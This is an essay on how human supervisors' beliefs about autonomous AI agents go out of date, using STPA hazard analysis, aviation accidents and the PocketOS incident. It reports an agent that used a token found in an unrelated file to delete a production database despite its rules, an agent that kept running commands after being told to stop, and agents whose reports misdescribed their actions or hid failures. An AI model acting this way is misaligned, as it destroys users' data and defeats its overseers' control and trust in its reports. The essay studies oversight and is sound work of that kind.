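# Outdated mental models in human supervisors of autonomous AI agents

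## What a supervisor believes about an agent and how those beliefs go out of date

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Its supervisor is the person who can direct, stop or correct it, and who is accountable for accepting its work. Most supervisors don't watch every step, but start the agent, do something else and come back later. When they next give an instruction or approve a result, they rely on their beliefs about how far the agent has got, what it has changed and which rules it is following. The agent has kept working in the meantime, so some of those beliefs may no longer be true. Systems safety engineers, who study how accidents arise in whole systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, call the general problem process model inconsistency. The term refers to a mismatch between what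 a controller believes about the thing it controls and its actual state.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to run three errands at once through Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. One errand was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into an online cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log, a text description of its steps, showed three items going into the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

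The participant read the log, as a conscientious supervisor would, and still came away with a false belief about the cart, even though a live view of the browser in the same interface showed its true state. The missing side dish harmed nobody, and the other eight completed attempts at the pizza errand came out right, so the episode doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

### The control loop

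Most of the vocabulary for analyzing such a case comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) starts from the feedback loop of control theory. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback, meaning any information about the process that reaches the controller. The process model is the controller's beliefs about the process, which it uses to choose the next action and which feedback keeps up to date.

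A thermostat has one of the simplest process models, containing only the current temperature, the target temperature and perhaps a rule or two about how heating changes a room. Air traffic control needs a much larger one. According to Leveson, both models must contain the same sort of information: how the variables should relate to each other, their current values, and how the process can move from one state to another. When the controller is a person, the process model is that person's mental model.

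In the pizza errand, the participant was the controller, the requests were control actions, and the log and the browser view were feedback. The agent was the controlled process, but it also controlled the cart. Leveson's scheme allows a controlled process to control another process below it. The supervisor therefore needs beliefs about both the agent and whatever the agent is working on. The agent's working record can also be wrong about the cart, and a supervisor who relies on that record will have the same mistaken belief.

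Leveson's central claim is that accidents most often result from a mismatch between the process model and the actual process, particularly when they arise from the way parts interact, which can happen without any part breaking. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought the doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave its mooring. The software of the Mars Polar Lander registered noise from a landing-leg sensor as touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, counts the lander among the losses in which every component operated to its specification. A false belief can lead a controller to give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give the right one at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late. The pizza participant omitted a necessary command because, believing three items were in the cart,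 they had no reason to ask for the missing one again.

The words "most often" deserve some caution because they rest on a series of accident analyses, not a count, and a mismatch is easy to find once everybody knows the true state. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how reviewers with hindsight wonder how a crew could have missed the critical fact. It is more useful for a supervisor to work out beforehand how a belief might become false.

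### Wrong from the start, never formed, or outdated

Some beliefs are wrong from the start. In the cart episode, bad feedback led the participant to believe that the cart held three items when it never had. Poor training or inaccurate documentation can also create false beliefs.

Other beliefs never form because the supervisor doesn't receive the information that would prompt them. In another task from the same study, the agent had to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, is an example from aviation. The cockpit displays left out waypoints (the coordinates that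 mark a route) once the aircraft had passed them, which was part of the reason the crew did not realise that the waypoint they were searching for was behind them.

An outdated belief was true when the person formed it, but became false when something changed without their knowledge. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Tests had originally shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactors during a restart. The catalyst's composition then changed over time, and nobody repeated the tests. Everyone involved still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, so the operators took alarms and pressure swings for normal and added heat because the reactor seemed slow to start. The safety devices worked as designed,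 but one of them closed the path to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas.

The outdated belief about the catalyst was one of several causes at Moerdijk. The operators also had no training in starting up the plant and no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. But the belief is a good example because it was once well founded. A careful check on the day it formed would have confirmed it, whereas the belief about the cart would have failed that check immediately. Catching an outdated belief takes a later check or some signal that its basis has changed, and the person who holds it has no obvious reason to ask for either.

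Even a supervisor's belief that an AI agent still has their instructions can go out of date. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an experiment in which context compaction, which shortens an agent's working record into a summary, dropped an instruction not to delete any messages. The agent then deleted three messages.

The end state does not always show whether a false belief was wrong from the start or went out of date. Suppose the pizza cart had held three items when the participant read the log, and the restaurant had then run out of fries. The log would still show three items, the cart would hold two, and the participant's belief would be the same. Only the times of the two events would show that the belief had once been true. Leveson also notes that a process model can be wrong for a short while because of delays in the loop, so every belief about a working agent is slightly old.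 The delay matters when the supervisor acts on the belief before the next feedback arrives.

### What the beliefs are about

According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), an operator must keep in mind the system's current state, its likely next actions and the limits of its performance. Leveson's accident cases suggest that the operator should also keep the system's surroundings in mind.

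Beliefs about state cover what the agent has done, what it is doing, and the current state of the files, accounts or shopping carts it works with. These beliefs can go out of date within seconds.

Beliefs about behaviour concern what the agent tends to do, such as whether it asks before deleting, whether it can read a certain kind of document, and what it does when a web page will not load. They usually last longer, so it is easy to forget that they also go out of date. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's accident model to AI, lists things that a human controller can misunderstand about such a system, including its goals, capabilities, past behaviour and the changes that a model update brings. An agent may keep the same name when its model changes, so what a supervisor learned about its habits last month may no longer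 be true.

People mostly learn how a system behaves by trying things. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study gave the agent requests without knowing whether it could carry them out, and expected to learn what it could do that way. In the 2004 report, Leveson goes further, claiming that operators can discover that a system has changed only by experimenting, and that they must occasionally cross the boundary of safe behaviour to learn where it now lies. The first claim seems too strong where a vendor announces its updates, although a supervisor can rarely tell from an announcement what will be different about a particular task.

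A supervisor's beliefs about an agent's surroundings can become false while the agent does nothing, for example when a colleague edits a file or a shop changes a price. Engineers who analysed the hazards of early heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming. Doctors later began to use the devices in children, which made the assumption false without requiring any change to the pacemaker.

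### Terms from the study of automation

A mental model is a person's beliefs about how a system behaves and what state it is in. It also affects what the person pays attention to, so someone who expects an agent to get dates wrong will look at the dates. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that mental models are harder to keep accurate for AI than for older automation, because users cannot inspect the AI's logic and may not know when it has changed.

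Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A supervisor who understands an agent very well in general can still have almost no situation awareness after an hour in a meeting. Feeling well informed is also weak evidence of situation awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between how people rated their own situation awareness and objective measures of it.

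A mode is a setting that determines which rules a system follows, such as asking before each action or acting without asking. Mode confusion is believing that the system is in one mode when it is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, discuss an airliner crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude, which at that moment also switched the aircraft into a mode called open descent, and the engines went to idle. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late to recover.

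An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. The operator's beliefs about the system become wrong before that, sometimes long before. Woods and Sarter found that pilots generally noticed the mismatch when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. They conclude that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been given an instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do next is weak.

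The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in taking over from automation after only monitoring it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that gives advice from stored rules), then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Their results indicate that awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information. Giving the operator more control reduced this loss of awareness.

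### What AI agents change

Many of these problems are older than AI agents. By 1993, cockpit automation already carried out long sequences alone and changed mode without a command. Pilots whom Woods and Sarter interviewed in the 1990s asked what the automation was doing now and how they had got into this mode. One remarked, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." A developer running four agents could say the same. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studies the supervision of coding agents with a framework that Thomas Sheridan developed for autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns.

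Unlike an instrument such as an altimeter, which can also be wrong, an AI agent writes its own account of its work. This agent report is the main thing many supervisors read. The surrounding software can also keep an action log, a record of the agent's tool calls and their results that the agent does not write. (The "log" in the cart episode, a set of text descriptions and summaries, was probably closer to a report.) *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents misdescribed the reasons for their actions or wrote reports that concealed failures. It is a position paper drawing on other people's studies, so it establishes that this happens but not how often. Such reports limit supervision because, as Leveson writes, a basic principle of system theory is that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Fluent prose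 adds to the problem. Endsley argues that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the less able people are to judge how far to trust it. That argument concerned chatbots, but it applies more strongly to agents because their reports describe events the reader did not see.

Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce output faster than users can meaningfully review it. Much of that output is text and code, which somebody has to read to judge. Autopilots also act faster than pilots, but a pilot can take in the result from a few instruments.

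An agent has no fixed list of behaviours. The flight management system that Sarter and Woods studied gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, which was enough to confuse them, but a manual could list them all. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. The analysis of a control loop begins by listing what the supervisor must know, and for an agent that list cannot consist of everything it might do.

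Experienced users have found ways of coping, but some of these create new beliefs that need checking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large company, and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. A passing test is evidence only about the behavior it covers, and only for the version of the code that the developer tested. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the code as a leading concern and 9 named outdated or incorrect context. Yet 11 of the 21 preferred to check in at key milestones, so their understanding of the work can go out of date between checks.

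## Listing what the supervisor must know and tracing where each belief comes from

A supervisor has only a handful of commands. They can start a task, approve an action, redirect the agent, stop it or accept its work. These commands can all be listed, unlike everything an AI agent might do. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Leveson built on the control loop, the analyst works out the circumstances in which each command would do harm, and the supervisor has to know about those circumstances.

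Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the procedure in a handbook for engineers that uses an aircraft's wheel brakes as its main example. The procedure's four steps work equally well for a hypothetical agent that moves a company's customer records from an old database to a new one while its supervisor does other work.

### From losses to unsafe commands

The analyst first lists the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable, such as missing customer records or a day without trading. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. Having no complete copy of the records is a hazard, while a mistake by the agent is only a possible cause of one, and Leveson and Thomas warn against mixing the two. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst then turns each hazard into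 a constraint that rules it out, such as "a complete copy of the records must exist at all times". A further constraint is that if the first one fails, somebody must notice and be able to restore the data.

The second step is to draw the control loops, with the supervisor above the agent and the agent above the databases. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. Leveson and Thomas use each controller's responsibilities to decide what feedback the drawing needs. A brake controller that must pulse an aircraft's brakes in a skid has to detect the skid, which it can do from the wheel speeds. A supervisor who decides when to remove the old database has to know whether every record has reached the new one, which they can learn by comparing the two. Sometimes the drawing alone shows that a controller can give a command but lacks the feedback to choose it safely, as when a supervisor has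 an approve button but no view of the database.

In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four forms of unsafe control action and state that no others are possible.

| Form of unsafe control action | Example for the supervisor of the migration agent |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command that the situation needs | Does not stop the agent while it is overwriting records that customers have just changed |
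| Giving a command that does harm | Approves deletion of the old database when the new one lacks some records |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Tells the agent to switch customers to the new database before it has finished copying |
| Ending a command too soon or letting it run too long | Leaves the agent with permission to change live data after the migration is over |

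The last form applies only to commands that stay in effect over time, such as a standing permission, which people easily forget they have granted. It doesn't apply to approving a single deletion.

Each entry describes the true circumstances and leaves out what the supervisor believes. "Approves deletion when the new database lacks some records" is a proper entry, while "approves deletion because they think the copy is complete" contains an explanation. Several false beliefs could lead to the same approval, and an analyst who writes one of them into the entry may never look for the others.

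Leveson and Thomas also keep an entry on the list when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail when it is needed. If a developer crosses out the dangerous approval because there are backups, the whole analysis depends on one belief about those backups.

### From an unsafe command to a belief and its source

The fourth step is to explain why a sensible controller would give the unsafe command. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) does this for the Mars Polar Lander by working backwards from the accident. The computer shut off the engines too early because its process model wrongly showed the lander on the ground. The model was wrong because the legs had vibrated as they unfolded and set off a touchdown signal.

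In the migration, the supervisor might have given approval because they believed the copy was complete, and believed that because an agent had reported it. The agent's report might in turn have been based on a count of files that ignored the records inside them. A chain like this is long enough when it reaches something somebody can change, which here would be the count.

Leveson and Thomas give four ways a process model can become false: the feedback is wrong, the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, the feedback arrives late or never, or nobody designed any feedback on that point. They also mention that a correct sensor reading can mislead, as when locked wheels on a moving aircraft give a wheel-speed reading of zero.

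An unsafe command can have causes other than a false belief, such as flaws in the controller's procedures or a bad instruction passed down by another controller. A safe command may also fail to take effect, which often creates a false belief. People tend to assume that a command they issued has been carried out, and they update their mental model without noticing. Someone who types "stop" to an agent and turns to other work now believes the agent has stopped, though their only evidence is that they asked it to.

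### Extensions for human controllers

The handbook recommends bringing in a human-factors expert when the controller is a person. Many engineering teams don't have one, so several researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to build some of that expertise into the method. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) refines the process model for US Air Force testing. France (2017) developed Engineering for Humans, a version of the method that aims to explain why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person taking it.

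Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a collaboration between General Motors and MIT that included France, show how the extension works. Their unsafe control action is a driver who does not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. They sort the beliefs that could explain it into three kinds:

- **Process state:** the driver thinks the parking system is on when it is off.
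- **Process behaviour:** the driver thinks the system will brake by itself.
- **Environment:** the driver thinks there is no obstacle, or has seen it and does not realise that the car will hit it.

For the migration agent, the corresponding beliefs might be that it has copied every record, that it asks before deleting anything, and that no colleague is editing the old database.

The analyst then asks how the person came to hold each belief and what would have changed it. In the parking case, the driver may not have noticed that the system had switched itself off, or may have noticed but not understood. A louder chime might help with the first problem but not the second. *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) lists the questions that France's method adds at this point, including what information stands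 out, what the operator expects to have to monitor, and how much effort it takes to get the information they need.

Asking where a belief came from and, separately, how it would later be corrected is particularly useful for finding beliefs that will go out of date. Suppose the supervisor learned in their first week with the agent that it asks before deleting. They had good reason to believe this, but if nothing they normally see would show them that it had changed, they will go on believing it after the change. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, includes this case in a set of prompts for analysts, describing a controller who is responsible for asking for new information but does not realise that the information they have is outdated. Another prompt describes a controller who is supposed to verify information but skips the step to save time,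 because errors are rare.

Green and colleagues also distinguish between a driver who believes there is a pedestrian in the way, one who believes there is none, and one who knows that they don't know. The third may decide to check, but the other two have no reason to. A supervisor returning to an agent after a meeting is therefore safer thinking "I don't know what the agent is doing" than "the agent is copying records", even though the second thought may well be true.

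Correct beliefs about the system are not always enough to make a supervisor step in. The driver may know that the parking system is on, that it has not reacted and that an obstacle lies ahead, and still wait for the computer to act, perhaps because they don't know they are allowed to brake while it is parking. A supervisor watching an agent repeat a failing command can wait too long for the same reason.

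Green and colleagues also compared four designs of the parking system, from one that only steers to one that steers, brakes, changes gear and watches for obstacles. The number of possible unsafe control actions by the computer rose from 5 to 28. The driver's number went from 42 to 41 to 38 and then up to 44, even though the computer had taken over more of the work. These counts don't measure how likely each action is, but they are a reason to doubt that a more capable agent leaves its supervisor with fewer things to get wrong.

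The method can be laborious. Phillips and colleagues applied it to a Dutch port where truck drivers were ignoring diversions and driving to closed terminals. They found 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios that could lead to them, but 29 measures were enough to address them all. One scenario involved an outdated belief, as drivers remembered a time when they could queue outside the terminal. Few people will write 400 scenarios before starting a coding agent, but a supervisor with an hour to spare could take the worst loss and trace the two or three commands most likely to lead to it.

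### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task.

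The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production data along with the backups attached to the volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars.

Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came a few days later. It confirms the command and the stray token, and adds that Railway had by then recovered the database. Crane also said the database had been recovered, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Both accounts of the incident come from interested parties. When Crane wrote his, he was angry, had contacted lawyers and did not yet know that the data would be recovered, while Abdelwahab was defending a product. The two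 accounts still agree on most of what matters for the analysis.

The losses here are the rental firms' records and their ability to trade. The hazard is a state in which PocketOS cannot restore its production data. In the control structure, Crane and his staff supervise the agent, the agent sends commands to Railway through its API, and the API controls the volume.

Nobody had a chance to approve or stop the deletion, because the API did not ask for confirmation and the deletion took only nine seconds. The unsafe control action came earlier, when PocketOS stored a token that could delete production data where the agent could read it. According to Crane, the company had created the token to add and remove web domains, believed it could do nothing else, and would never have stored it had it known otherwise.

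| Belief | Truth | Feedback that could have corrected it | Was it ever true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token can only manage web domains | It gave access to everything in the account, including deletion of volumes | A clear statement of its powers when PocketOS created it | Never |
| The backups would survive the loss of the volume | Deleting the volume took the attached backups with it | A line in Railway's documentation, or a practice recovery | Never |
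| The agent's written rules will prevent destructive actions | The agent deleted the volume despite them | Earlier public reports of agents ignoring such rules, or a trial on data that did not matter | Never |
| The agent is working in staging | It had begun to act on production | A request for confirmation that named the production volume | Yes, until the agent used the token |
| The production database is intact | It was gone | An alarm when the database stopped responding | Yes, until the deletion |

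Crane states only the first belief outright. The others are inferences from what evidently surprised him, and someone at PocketOS may have known that one or more of these beliefs were wrong.

The two outdated beliefs caused little of the damage. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the belief that the database was intact cannot have lasted longer. The belief that the agent was working in staging became outdated moments before the deletion, so even a perfectly informed supervisor would have had only seconds to react. The beliefs that mattered more were already false before the agent started, and PocketOS could have checked them without time pressure.

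The belief that the agent cannot reach production from staging is harder to classify. It was false by the time the agent began its task, because the token was in a file. It may have been true until somebody put the token there. If so, a colleague's routine work on web domains made it outdated without any change to the agent or its instructions.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane claims that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or to a single project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it may not have been able to do its job, because the domains were presumably those of the live service. Apart from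 a login scheme for outside apps, Abdelwahab does not describe any token that could change domains and nothing else.

The agent is also a controller, and it may have had a false belief too. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is correct, as in the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite.

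The same text quotes one of the agent's rules, which forbade destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code. Read literally, the rule did not cover a request to delete a storage volume, so a supervisor who was reassured by it would have been assuming that the agent would apply it to other destructive actions. An agent may not follow even an explicit instruction. Crane recounts a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

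After the deletion, Crane was aware that he did not know whether Railway could recover the data. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him. It had separate copies offsite, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. Given the feedback he had, going back to the old copy was a sensible decision.

Part of the table is now out of date. At the time, Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, while the API deleted it at once. Abdelwahab reports that deletions through the API now allow 48 hours as well, and that Railway also delays deleting the backups. Anyone who learned how Railway works from Crane's post and has not checked since holds an outdated belief. Railway's documentation doesn't settle whether backup deletion is delayed, because its *Backups* page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups but does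 not mention a delay.

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, criticises STPA for assuming that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios at the design stage. PocketOS supports this criticism less than it first seems to. Few people would have predicted that an agent would respond to a credential problem by searching unrelated files for a token, but an analyst working backwards from the loss would not have needed to. They would have asked what could delete the production data, and a full list of the account's tokens would have been part of the answer. The criticism is stronger where nobody can draw up such a list, and Leveson and Thomas themselves call their guide to possible causes "almost surely incomplete".

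### Whether it is enough to check the outcome

For a good deal of work, a supervisor needs none of this and can just inspect the result when the agent finishes, by running the program or counting the records. If an agent drafts a document or edits a separate copy of some code, the supervisor can throw a bad result away and lose only the time spent on it. Knowing exactly what the agent was doing halfway through would add very little.

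The problem arises with actions that the supervisor cannot undo. Crane found out about the deletion quickly, but that did not bring the data back. It can be hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost a database asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different. PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway had safeguards against, whereas this customer had erased the contents with a command inside the database. The chance of recovery depends on how the data was deleted, even though the owner's loss is much the same.

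An outcome check also covers only the places where the supervisor thinks to look. Someone checking the PocketOS agent's work would naturally have opened the staging environment, where the task was. Some mistakes are also not visible in the result. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' aquarium task, the agent could assume where the family lived without checking and still produce a plausible figure for the savings. A supervisor who saw the agent make that assumption could correct it in a sentence, but one who saw only the figure would have to redo the sum to find the error.

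Stepping in midway works only if there is time to do it, and at PocketOS there was none. The objection and the reply to it therefore hold in different conditions:

- **Checking the outcome is enough** when the supervisor can reverse everything the agent is able to change, the chance to reverse it lasts longer than the gap between checks, and the checks cover all of it.
- **The supervisor needs up-to-date beliefs during the work** when a mistake develops slowly enough for somebody to step in, and a later check would miss it or come too late.
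- **The supervisor has to get the relevant beliefs right before starting the agent** when an action is both fast and irreversible. What matters then is which accounts and data the agent can reach.

An action can move from one group to another. With a 48-hour delay, a supervisor who looks every day can catch the deletion of a Railway volume by checking the outcome. Crane instead asks for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. That would give the supervisor time to intervene, but a person who believes the agent is working in staging will probably approve a request to "delete volume". The request therefore has to include the fact that the volume holds production data.

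### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, not just check the outcome. These systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and those that banks use to assess borrowers.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

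In STPA's terms, knowing the system's capacities and limitations means having beliefs about its behaviour, monitoring supplies beliefs about its state, and reversing and halting are control actions. The list has no separate item for the system's surroundings, where the PocketOS token would belong.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. Routine software maintenance is not one of the listed uses, so a European company in PocketOS's position would normally have no duties under Article 14 even after those dates.

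## Keeping track of which rules the agent is working under

PocketOS's agent deleted the volume despite written rules against destructive actions. Part of the difficulty is that supervisors use "rules" to mean two things. The first is a permission mode, a setting in the software around the agent. A coding agent usually has a handful of these modes. The strictest lets it read and plan but change nothing, the middle ones require the supervisor's approval for some or all actions, and the loosest requires no approval. The second is an instruction, which is text in the agent's working record, such as "ask me before you delete anything". The software applies a permission mode even if the agent has no record of it, but an instruction works only while it is in the record and only if the agent follows it.

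Telling an agent in a typed instruction to ask before acting feels much the same to a supervisor as changing a setting. Either way, the supervisor then believes the agent is in a mode where it asks first. That belief can become outdated, and most of what researchers know about how this happens comes from studying airliners.

### What pilots knew about their modes

Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reports on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, but about 55% of those with more than a year's experience on it agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20% said they did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route.

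Sarter and Woods then asked 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe specific surprises. The 135 who replied (15%) sent in 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Most often, the pilot had told the aircraft to climb or descend at a fixed rate, the airspeed had drifted too far, and the system had switched to a different mode to protect the speed. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply without anyone touching the controls. Because few pilots answered and the questionnaire asked for surprises, the reports show what kinds of confusion occur but not how common they are.

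A simulator study avoided that problem by putting every participant in the same awkward situations. Twenty pilots, fourteen with experience on the aircraft type and six finishing their training, flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Few had trouble with routine tasks. Before take-off, Sarter and Woods asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle is still moving the thrust levers towards take-off power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they advance again. Sixteen of the twenty didn't mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

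Some of the pilots who got this wrong could explain the autothrottle correctly afterwards. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert, meaning that a person can recite it but doesn't use it when it's needed. A quiz on an agent's permission modes could therefore overstate how well its supervisor will handle them.

Pilots in the simulator also made a mistake much like one that supervisors of agents make. Five of the six trainees and two of the fourteen experienced pilots entered a new target for the aircraft but did not switch on a mode that would fly to it. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand a new target as a request to go there. A supervisor who types "confirm before acting" to an agent makes a similar assumption, that the agent will treat those words as binding until further notice, as a human assistant would.

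Pilots can miss a mode change even though the cockpit displays the current modes. In eye-tracking research, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a difficult one-hour scenario in a full simulator. They watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the mode indications, and they frequently failed to check that a mode they had selected was on or to notice when one changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. In the earlier simulator study, too, some pilots took minutes to notice that the radio signal guiding their descent had failed, although they were looking directly at the display where its indications had disappeared.

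With a simple device such as a word processor, mode confusion can cause harm only after a person does something. Sarter and Woods point out that a system that carries out long sequences of actions alone removes this protection, because harm can come from the person's failure to step in. The crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 had more than a minute to step in.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the causes in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, reproduces much of the full report's timeline.

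The pilot flying was an experienced captain learning the 777. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a relief first officer observed from behind. The weather was clear, but the runway's electronic descent guidance was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. Five nautical miles from the runway, they were about 400 feet too high.

The pilot had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing and try again. To descend faster, he then selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the target altitude. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Pulling the levers back also put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves them wherever the pilot puts them.

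In HOLD mode, the autothrottle would not take control of the speed again when the pilot let go of the levers, and it would not turn itself on to add power if the speed fell too low. The pilot believed it would do both. The mode display at the top of the instrument panel's main screen showed the word HOLD in green, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

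The thrust levers stayed at idle for seventy seconds, and the aircraft slowed below the 137 knots the crew had selected. The instructor noticed the low speed at about 200 feet and thought the autothrottle might not be working. An alert sounded eleven seconds before impact. He pushed the levers forward about four seconds later, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

The crew held two false beliefs. They believed that the autothrottle always guards the speed, which had never been true. They also believed that it was controlling the speed at that moment. This second belief was outdated: it had been true for about two and a half minutes, while the autothrottle was in its speed mode, and became false when the pilot selected flight level change. A glance at the display could have corrected it, but the crew's belief that the autothrottle always guards the speed gave them no reason to look. William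 Bramble, who worked on the investigation, made much the same point in a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. People look where they expect something to need watching, and this crew did not expect to have to watch the airspeed. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24.

Nobody on board appears to have had one other mode rule in mind. Each pilot has a flight director, which draws guidance on the screen for the pilot to follow. With the autopilot disconnected, turning off both flight directors at the same time would have reset the autothrottle to its speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning the instructor's side back on. This time the instructor left his on throughout, although he later told investigators that he had followed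 the usual practice. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this way of using the switches.

Few people seem to have known about HOLD, so the problem was probably not just that these three pilots were badly prepared. An NTSB member quoted by FlightGlobal said that a government test pilot flying the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, did not understand the feature either. But one Asiana instructor had encountered the exception himself and taught his students about it. They included the pilot who was flying that day, though the warning evidently did not help him.

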